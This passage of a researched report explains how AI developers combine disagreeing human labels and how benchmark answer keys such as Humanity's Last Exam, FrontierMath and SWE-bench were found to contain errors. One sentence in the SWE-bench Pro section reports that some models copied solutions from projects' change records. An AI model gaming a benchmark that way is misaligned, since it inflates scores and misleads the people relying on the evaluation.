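4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing much.

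After the first round, the guesses are probabilities, so a claim with an 80% chance of containing an error counts as 0.8 of an error when the algorithm updates the raters' rates.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a claim contains an error. The algorithm multiplies the share of all claims that contain an error by each rater's probability of giving the label they gave if this claim contained an error. It calculates the same product assuming the claim is correct, then divides the first product by the sum of the two.

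Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says "error", and two who are right 60% of the time say "correct". If errors are as common as not, the two possibilities compare as follows:

| Possibility | Calculation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contains an error | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.072 |
| The claim is correct | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.018 |

The probability that the claim contains an error is 0.072 / 0.090, or 80%, so the better rater overrules the other two. If only 5% of claims contain an error, the first numbers in the two calculations become 0.05 and 0.95. The probability then falls to about 17%, so the better rater has probably made a mistake, even though the labels are the same.

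This example gives each rater a single accuracy rate. Dawid and Skene's method estimates separate rates for claims with and without errors, which helps when raters miss many errors but rarely raise false alarms. Suppose 5% of claims contain an error, and three raters each catch 20% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct claims. If one rater flags a claim and the other two pass it, the probability that it contains an error is about 41%. Majority vote would pass this claim, even though it is worth checking again.

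*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters are likely to have different systematic biases, and says it outperforms majority vote when the raters' errors follow different patterns.

### Where the weighting goes wrong

Dawid–Skene assumes that, for a given right answer, raters make mistakes independently. If three raters who are each right 80% of the time agree, and the two possible answers are equally common, the algorithm assigns their answer a 98% probability of being right. But if all three pasted the claim into the same chatbot, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability should be 80%. They will also look accurate because they keep agreeing with each other. A lone rater who checks the dates and finds an error the others missed will look unreliable, and the algorithm will give that person less weight.

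It also treats all claims with the same right answer as equally difficult. GLAD, a later method, sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. GLAD can therefore handle items that leave people guessing, but it can't identify an item that misleads nearly everyone, because the labels show the same agreement as when nearly everyone is right.

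It is also hard to estimate what share of errors a rater catches when errors are rare. If a rater labels 200 claims and 5% are wrong, they see only ten errors, which isn't enough for the estimate. Adding verified answers helps. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine labels from two language models, and started the calculation from 400 items that people had labelled carefully.

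Results also depend on how the algorithm is implemented. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts every rater's accuracy between 50% and 100%, which is sensible because the algorithm could otherwise settle on a solution in which everyone is usually wrong. But it ignores how common each answer is, which amounts to assuming that errors are as frequent as correct claims. In the example above, this assumption accounts for the whole difference between 80% and 17%.

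The last assumption is that every item has one right answer. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested what happens when some items don't, using 150 simulated raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each item had five labels, and the two groups sincerely disagreed on some items. As these items became more common, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related methods still recovered the majority's views but got more of the minority's views wrong.

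NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group while allowing for careless raters. In simulations, it recovered most of both groups' views, and its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an extension of Dawid–Skene. However, the simulated raters fit NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, because every attentive rater gave their group's answer. Real groups are less uniform. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that differences between individuals on particular items explain much of the variation, so a rater's background is a limited guide to their answers. Separate answers for each group may suit harm labels, where agreement can vary with background, but they make little sense for judging whether a passage supports a claim.

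Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, judged raters by their own consistency rather than by their agreement with each other. They showed a language model ten of a rater's labels, had it predict the rest, and dropped raters whose labels it predicted badly. Their preferred threshold removed about 30% of the raters from one set of comments labelled for offensiveness and 45% from another. They acknowledge that the method can't reliably tell justified disagreement from inconsistency. It also wouldn't help much with grounding, because a rater who approves every claim without reading it is perfectly consistent.

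### Keeping the spread of labels

Developers can also keep the split between raters instead of choosing one answer. If three of five raters find a reply interesting, the developer can record a "soft label" of 60% "yes" and 40% "no" and train a model to predict those shares. A model can also learn to predict each rater's answer separately, which keeps track of who disagreed. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls it "obviously inappropriate" to train on combined labels when the task is subjective.

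*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the Learning with Disagreements competition, in which fifteen teams predicted soft labels (the share of raters who chose each answer), individual raters' labels or both. In one item from a sarcasm dataset, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four raters scored the sarcasm of this answer as 1, 3, 1 and 2 out of 6, so the soft label was 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3.

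The table compares the best system on each dataset with a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. The numbers measure error, so lower is better. They are on different scales, so readers can compare them only within a row and task.

| Dataset | Raters | Soft labels, baseline → best | Individual labels, baseline → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 1.170 → 0.746 | 0.239 → 0.156 |
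| Irony | 506 | 0.518 → 0.422 | 0.316 → 0.289 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 3.231 → 0.983 | 0.362 → 0.080 |
| NLI (from VariErr) | 4 | 0.595 → 0.233 | 0.345 → 0.124 |

Disagreement is therefore partly predictable, so it isn't all random error. But the baseline was very weak because it ignored the text, and the competition didn't test whether soft labels produce a better model than majority labels. The largest gains came on the two datasets where the same four people labelled everything and explained their answers. The best systems used those explanations, which can largely reveal the label. On the irony dataset, which had 506 raters and no explanations, the best system still got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline.

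The winning team, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of each rater's earlier labels as would fit in its prompt. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether these systems can predict the opinions of someone new.

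### When preferences diverge

This approach clearly suits preference labels, because people want different things from a chatbot. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from that of *Averaging Bias*) studied two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of responses. Raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where every preference was slight.

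The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why the raters disagreed. Length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. Vague requests contributed to 20% of disputes in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, and formatting to 20% and 32%. A dispute could have more than one cause.

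Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements reflect personal preference rather than rater error. The disputes over length and formatting support this, but the study couldn't measure careless mistakes by raters, because the raters weren't asked to relabel anything and the list of causes didn't include such mistakes. The list did include errors in the responses, which contributed to 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In some of those cases, one rater probably missed an error that another noticed.

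Ordinary reward models don't capture disagreement between raters. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite responses. A chatbot trained with that reward model would learn one side's preference almost as firmly as if everybody shared it. Training on every rater's labels separately didn't solve the problem.

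Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, with a mean and a variance. The model subtracts one response's score from the other's and calculates the probability of each verdict. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more counts as a strong preference. If the means are close and the variances are large, people are likely to disagree about the pair.

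On MultiPref, this model picked the response that raters preferred 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for a standard model trained on majority labels. But when given one disputed pair and one on which raters agreed, it ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time, while the standard model did so 45.8% of the time, slightly less often than guessing would. A version that predicted the full spread of HelpSteer2's five-point scores reached 64.8% on this comparison, but its accuracy at picking the preferred response was about two points lower than the standard model's.

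These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the new reward models, so it isn't known whether users would notice a difference. They suggest using the models to find divisive pairs, which developers could then remove or handle separately.

Ivey and colleagues point out that keeping the spread also keeps mistakes and careless answers, and a model cannot distinguish these from sincere dissent. The spread is also a rough estimate when there are few raters. If three out of five say "yes", the 95% interval for the share of all potential raters who would say "yes" runs from about 15% to 95%. A model can average out some of this noise over many similar items, but the 60% for any one item is still very unreliable.

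### Choosing a method

Before combining any labels, a developer should have the raters relabel a sample of disputed items, give reasons and judge each other's reasons. If the reasons show that raters understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite it and collect new labels, because none of the methods above can correct for raters answering a different question.

Developers should adjudicate disagreements when a source or written rule can settle them and a single wrong label matters, as in a test set. Adjudicators should record the evidence for each decision because they can disagree too, as Cecil and Freedman's doctors and fact-checkers did. Weighting the labels is better when there are too many items to adjudicate, each rater has labelled hundreds of them, and there are enough verified answers to check the raters' estimated error rates. Developers should keep the spread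 of labels when there is nothing to look up and attentive raters stand by different answers but accept that the others' reasons make sense.

The passage neither supports nor contradicts the earlier claim that *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles. Suppose two raters choose "supported" and one chooses "not in the passage". Majority vote would give the wrong label, and Dawid–Skene might too if the first two raters have good records. When asked why, those two say they already knew the claim was true, although the instructions told them to ignore what they already knew. An adjudicator can read the passage and correct the label to "not in the passage". If a training set is too large for adjudication, the developer could test raters on claims that are true but missing from the passage and weight their labels by the results, since several raters may make this same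 mistake.

Suppose five raters judge whether the earlier reply to the user who had played their cello for their grandmother, "Oh, I wish I could have heard it!", would make the user want to carry on. Three say yes because it is warm, and two say no because it gives the user nothing to answer. Weeks later, each rater gives the same answer as before, and all five find both reasons sensible. The developer should record 60% "yes" and 40% "no". If one of the two who said no had instead explained that they thought the user was speaking, the developer should drop that label as a mistake and record 75% "yes".

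## Technical fields where few people can check the answer

An adjudicator can settle a dispute about *Wonderwall Music* by rereading a paragraph. Disputes about a protein, a proof or a change to a large program are harder to settle because the developer first has to find someone able to do it, and sometimes no such person exists.

### Why qualified raters run out

Checking answers can take a very long time. FrontierMath is a set of 338 very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If three people each solved every problem from scratch, at eight hours a problem, they would need about 8,000 hours in total, or more than four working years. Few people could do this work, because a number theorist may be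 little help with a problem in algebraic geometry.

Experts also differ, as the doctors who adjudicated medical answers for Cecil and Freedman did.

Epoch AI (2026) also tests models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People or models have since solved 17 of them. There was no answer key, so someone had to check the arguments in those solutions.

The most awkward cause of unreliable labels is that the model may be better than the available raters. GPT-5 found far more of the errors in Cecil and Freedman's medical answers than the first-pass raters did, and an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged serious errors that expert mathematicians had missed. A developer then can't assume that the rater is right when a rater and a strong model disagree.

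### How GPQA tested its own experts

GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, then other specialists and highly skilled people from outside the field tried to answer them. The outsiders could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. The aim was to find questions that skilled outsiders couldn't answer even with a search engine.

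*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders got 34% right after half an hour of searching. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes discovered later. Random guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders only about 12%, so searching helped the outsiders very little.

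The gap between the experts and the outsiders with a search engine is good evidence that expertise mattered. Developers could cheaply run the same comparison on a sample of items. If the outsiders do as well as the experts, the developer is paying for expertise that the task doesn't need.

But 65% is low for experts whose answers are meant to confirm the key. A developer who hired one such expert per question would record many wrong labels. GPQA therefore includes a smaller set called Diamond, with 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. If a question's official answer is wrong and both validators are guessing, they would both pick that answer only one time in 16, so requiring both to match the official answer removes most such questions. This rule doesn't protect against a mistake that is common in the field, because the question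 writer and both validators may share it.

The same rule makes the experts' scores on Diamond useless as a human benchmark. Diamond includes only questions that both validators answered correctly, so a fair comparison with a model would need new experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

### The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, with mathematics making up 41%. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models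 failed to answer correctly. People with graduate degrees then reviewed these questions, with one to three reviews per question in the first round.

Testing questions against models is a sensible way to find hard ones, but it also favours questions with wrong answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and that the models "failed" on all of these. That would be 3,500 faulty questions among the 13,000 that went forward, or 27%, even though every contributor was honest and 95% of the drafts were sound. (Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, so the real figures would differ.)

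The reviewers then had to catch those errors, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, told them they didn't need to verify all the reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, noticed the problem when it tried its agents on the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of those agents and independent specialists. Published research directly contradicted the official answer for about 29% of the questions and supported it for about half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

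*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reproduces some of the examples. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that papers listing the Earth's noble gases don't include it. Another question asked what adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on. The official answer was nectar, and the question writer cited several papers, but FutureHouse couldn't find any such record. The snakefly example is weaker evidence of an error, because the search may have missed a paper reporting a rare observation.

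The 29% figure covers only chemistry and biology, and it measures conflicts with the literature, which can itself be out of date or wrong. The stated margin of 3.7 points can't include uncertainty about what counts as a conflict. FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, because its agents were marked wrong whenever they disagreed with an incorrect answer key.

Phan and colleagues responded by adding their own review to the paper. They estimated expert disagreement at about 15% for the whole benchmark and 18% for a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They also argued that such rates are normal for very hard questions, since doctors often disagree about complex health topics.

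The measured rate of dissent depends heavily on how many reviewers must reject an answer for it to count. Suppose an answer is right and three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. At least one will reject it 27% of the time, but two or more will do so only 3% of the time. If one rejection is enough, most of the answers counted may therefore be correct ones rejected by mistake. Requiring more rejections would miss a wrong answer that only one reviewer knew enough to reject. Neither 18% nor 29% is the share of wrong answers, though that share is probably not small.

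### Repairing the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked the question, answer and reasoning separately, the team ran several leading models eight times on each question, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, while the other 689 remain uncertain. For the corrections, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and in-house experts chose one or combined them.

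Roughly half of the 73% of HLE questions that did not pass unchanged had a valid answer, so that figure overstates how much of the benchmark was broken. Many corrections affected only the reasoning supplied with the answer, which is not used in scoring. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is right. They left questions in other subjects uncertain as a precaution, which partly explains the high rates of uncertainty in engineering and the humanities.

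One of the repairs shows how fine the judgement can be. In the technique concerned, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The new answer is exactly 100%. That is correct for the algorithm, but an engineer describing a real machine could reasonably defend the original.

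Correcting the benchmark raised models' scores by about 8 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of this gain may be circular, because the experts saw the models' answers when they decided which questions needed attention. Alibaba's own Qwen models were also among those tested. But the ranking barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and the only difference was a small gap between two models that had been tied for fourth.

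### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, and many of the answers are numbers or formulas that a computer can compare with the key. These conditions seem to favor a reliable reference set, but in a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, and a human review followed.

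The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The share was no higher in the hardest tier, at 19 of 50 problems.

The 42% includes every problem that Epoch corrected or removed for an error. It isn't an error rate for the answer key, because the list of changes doesn't separate wrong official answers from problems that needed only clearer wording. The figure also doesn't show how many errors remain. The review covered all the tiers, but the AI reviewer wouldn't have flagged a problem if it had made the same mistake as the author. As with HLE, scores went up while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's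 posts.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This means most outsiders can't check the problems themselves, though it doesn't explain the errors. Epoch has published only twelve problems.

### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in public software projects. Hidden tests from each project's history determine whether a fix works, which seems to avoid the need for an expert's verdict. But in 2024, OpenAI still had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

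By early 2026, the best models had stalled at around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

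In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs together and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, where tests that reject correct solutions would be concentrated. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The real total could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362. Those are more likely to have the opposite fault, tests so lenient that a wrong fix passes. Three engineers had already approved each of the 82 problems. Many of these faults are hard to notice until a correct solution fails the tests, and the first reviewers may have had no correct solution except the original fix.

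OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those got a deeper review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all the tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1% of all the tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

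Nobody looked closely at the 445 unflagged tasks, so both figures leave out any faults the filter missed. The engineers also knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged. They formed a view before reading the automated analysis, which helps, but people who expect a fault tend to find one. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%.

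The best model scored 80.3% even though roughly 30% of the tasks were labelled "broken", so the broken tasks it passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests explain some of this. The engineers found them in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than any other fault, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A faulty test can therefore raise or lower a score, and the 30% figure doesn't show which effect was larger.

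### Experts on their own questions

Most questions that professionals ask don't have a short answer that a computer can compare with a key. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, asked 524 experts from 32 fields to write questions that had come up in their work or that made them curious. Each expert needed formal education and at least three years' work in their field. One architect asked what to consider before reusing the foundation of a demolished building. Six AI systems answered the questions, and 484 of the experts then judged answers to their own questions.

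Asking experts to judge answers to their own questions solves the problem of matching experts to items, because the person who wrote a question usually knows enough to judge the answer. It also gives the expert a reason to care about the answer. The experts judged whether each sentence was relevant, was correct and needed a citation, and whether the cited source was reliable and supported the sentence. They then corrected the answer. The final set has 2,177 questions.

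The experts were often unsure, marking just over half the sentences "definitely correct", although in many fields they rated more than 85% at least "probably correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to be confident in a short time. Checking citations revealed clearer problems. About 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked full support from their source, and about half of the medical claims cited a source that the experts did not consider fully reliable. When GPT-4 generated citations without retrieving sources, more than 60% of the pages were unrelated to the claim, even though the web addresses often looked plausible.

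Only one expert judged each answer, so the study can't measure how often experts agree. Malaviya and colleagues checked 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, two fields they knew, and agreed with more than 85% of the labels on most of the questions asked. But they were deciding whether to accept an existing label, which is easier than choosing one independently. An expert judging an answer to their own question can recognise an obvious mistake, but may miss a subtle one if they asked because they didn't know the answer.

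### Turning an expert's knowledge into a rubric

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain, with points for each. Experts write it once, and other people or a language model can then use it to grade any number of answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics written by physicians to grade answers to health questions.

An invented rubric for the architect's question might look like this:

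| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that an engineer must establish how much weight the old foundation can bear | +5 |
| Recommends testing the concrete and the ground | +5 |
| Mentions that building rules may have changed | +3 |
| Says that the old drawings are enough to go on | −5 |

An answer that meets the first two criteria and breaks none gets 10 of a possible 13 points, or 77%. If it also claims that the old drawings are enough, it gets 5 points, or 38%.

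A rubric lets graders assess many answers with little expert time. They can agree on whether an answer mentions testing the concrete, even if they wouldn't have thought of that point themselves. But their agreement doesn't show that the rubric is right. Another engineer might give building rules five points or add groundwater as an essential point. To measure how much experts disagree, a developer would have to ask two of them to write rubrics for the same question separately, then check whether both rubrics rank the answers in the same order.

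A rubric also misses any error its writer didn't foresee. An answer could earn all 13 points here and still cite a building regulation that doesn't exist. For factual grounding, a rubric can test whether the important facts are present, but someone still has to check the other claims one by one.

For GDPval, a set of work tasks, OpenAI instead has professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. Reviewers can penalise faults that nobody foresaw, but the developer has to pay for expert time on every new answer. OpenAI calls the method resource-intensive.

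### What each substitute can certify

Developers who can't get a reliable human judgment on every answer can use several substitutes, but none establishes quite the same thing.

| Substitute | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The program gave the expected results on the test cases | Other cases, and whether the tests match the request |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement means what the author claims |
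| Reference answer | The final answer matches the key | Whether the key is right and the reasoning sound |
| Rubric | A grader found the listed features | Anything not on the list |
| Later outcome | The predicted event happened | Whether the reasoning was good or lucky |

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, so tiredness and a confident tone have no effect on the result. But the translation into formal language can be wrong. If the formal version of a theorem begins with a condition that nothing can satisfy, such as "for every even number that is odd", the program will accept a proof even though the theorem applies to nothing. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the hundreds of lines of proof that follow. Most claims in ordinary conversation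 can't be put into this form.

Reference answers are easy to use but can be hard to create, as the audits show. Grading against them also gives credit to right answers reached by bad reasoning. HLE's organisers encouraged contributors to change a question, for instance by adding more options, when a model got the right answer for the wrong reason.

Later outcomes are the only substitute here that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion in advance. If a model predicts that a compound will dissolve, a chemist can test it. But outcomes can take years, and some can never be observed. When a patient follows one recommendation, nobody learns what would have happened under another. A single outcome is also little evidence of whether 70% confidence in a prediction was justified. Checking that requires many such predictions, about 70% of which should come true.

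### More proofs than mathematicians can read

In mathematics, models can produce work faster than people can check it. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems set by specialists. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI later published ten further results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and this time its staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

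In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. If a specialist needed 20 hours per manuscript, which is a guess, checking all 722 would take over 14,000 hours, or about eight working years. Some proofs would take far longer than 20 hours.

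If a manuscript includes a formal proof, the specialist can concentrate on whether the theorem is stated correctly and whether it is new or interesting. If it doesn't, the specialist has to follow the whole argument, and readers easily miss a single false step in a fluent proof. Until somebody has checked the argument, the manuscript should be labeled "unchecked". Treating unchecked manuscripts as correct, for example in training data, would repeat the mistake of counting unflagged sections of medical answers as free of errors.

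The pressure on reviewers extends beyond one company. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Part of that increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose it, and only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $60,000 to pay experts $100 an hour to label answers as right or wrong. The developer could get one label on as many answers as possible, or get three independent labels on each answer and send every disagreement to an adjudicator.

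The calculation assumes that a label takes an hour and is right 85% of the time, which is generous compared with GPQA's experts. It also assumes that adjudication takes two hours and is right 95% of the time, and that everyone's mistakes are random and independent.

Under the first option, the money buys 600 labels, of which about 90 are wrong. Under the second, all three experts agree on the right label 61% of the time and on the wrong one 0.3% of the time. The other 38% of answers go to adjudication, so labeling an answer costs $377 on average and the developer can afford to label 159 answers. The final label is right in about 98% of cases (0.614 + 0.3825 × 0.95).

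| | One label | Three labels and adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled | 600 | 159 |
| Labels that are right | 85% | 98% |
| Measured score of a system that is right 80% of the time | 71% ± 3.6 | 79% ± 6.4 |
| Cost of telling an 80% system from a 90% one | $62,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost of telling a 97% system from a 99% one | $1,119,000 | $657,000 |

The third row gives 95% intervals. The last two rows give the total cost of labelling enough answers from both systems that the expected gap between their scores is twice its standard error, assuming the scores are independent.

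Single labels give a precise but wrong score of 71%, with an interval that lies entirely below the true 80%. The developer could correct this by buying 450 single labels and spending most of the remaining money on fully adjudicating 50 of those answers, but the corrected score would be uncertain by about 11 points either way, more than if the developer had adjudicated 159 answers from the start.

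Single labels are still better value for ranking two mediocre systems, and probably for training data, where a model can average out some random noise. Multiple labels per item are better value for comparing very good systems, because when both systems are right nearly all the time, a 15% label error rate is much larger than the difference between them.

The assumptions favour the second option. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators often disagreed with colleagues from their own profession, so 95% accuracy may be out of reach. At 80%, the final labels would be right 92% of the time instead of 98%. It is also doubtful that experts make their errors independently, because three engineers approved each of the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. If 5% of the answers would mislead every expert in the field, all three labels for those answers will agree on the wrong verdict, so no adjudicator will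 see them. The developer should therefore send some unanimous answers to adjudication too, starting with those where several strong models agree with each other and disagree with the experts.

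## Using AI to help raters or replace some of them

Some developers already use AI to decide which answers people should recheck, picking those on which strong models disagree with experts. AI can also label the easier items or give raters material to help with the harder ones. Replacing a rater altogether costs the least but is the hardest option to justify.

### Splitting the work by confidence

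In a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain and colleagues tried both dividing the work between AI and human raters and using AI to help the raters. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, Gemini stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

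The AI checker was Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

DeepMind ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the checker's label, and its share of the remaining outputs became the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs were "accurate", the label was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The score could not fall below 0.5 because each output gave one of two verdicts. The score measures consistency, so a mistake that the checker repeats in every run gets a confidence of 1. Still, the checker was more accurate when its confidence was higher.

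People labeled the sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower, and the checker's label was used for the rest. The table compares the checker with the majority vote of crowd raters who worked without help. The first row is derived from the other two, which come from the paper.

| Checker's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
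| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 10.8 percentage points more often than the AI, a difference of about 30 sentences. Having people label just those sentences, 15% of the 1,918, raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which they acknowledge as a limitation. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the exact choice mattered little. A bigger concern is that most of the remaining mistakes are in sentences the checker was confident about, which no person would see under this system. The checker mislabelled about 125 of these, while people mislabelled about 80 of the 280 uncertain sentences.

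### Evidence without a verdict

DeepMind next tested whether the checker could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was less accurate than people on those sentences. Ten separate groups of about 72 crowd raters took part. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the checker's output, and the last saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdicts, was the only form of help that raised their accuracy significantly. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences, split by whether the checker's verdict was right.

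| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw everything except the confidence score did very well when the checker was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm, but accuracy on the checker's mistakes fell significantly when the verdict came with a confidence score or a written argument.

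Raters who are given a written argument have a reason to stop looking further. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues describes this over-reliance as a trade-off in which people save effort by accepting advice. Raters who get only quotations still have to decide what the quotations mean. Because the quotations are copied word for word from web pages, they can be useful even when the checker draws the wrong conclusion from them.

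The result for quotations (p = 0.023) needs some caution because DeepMind compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Quotations also made raters slower, as did every other kind of help.

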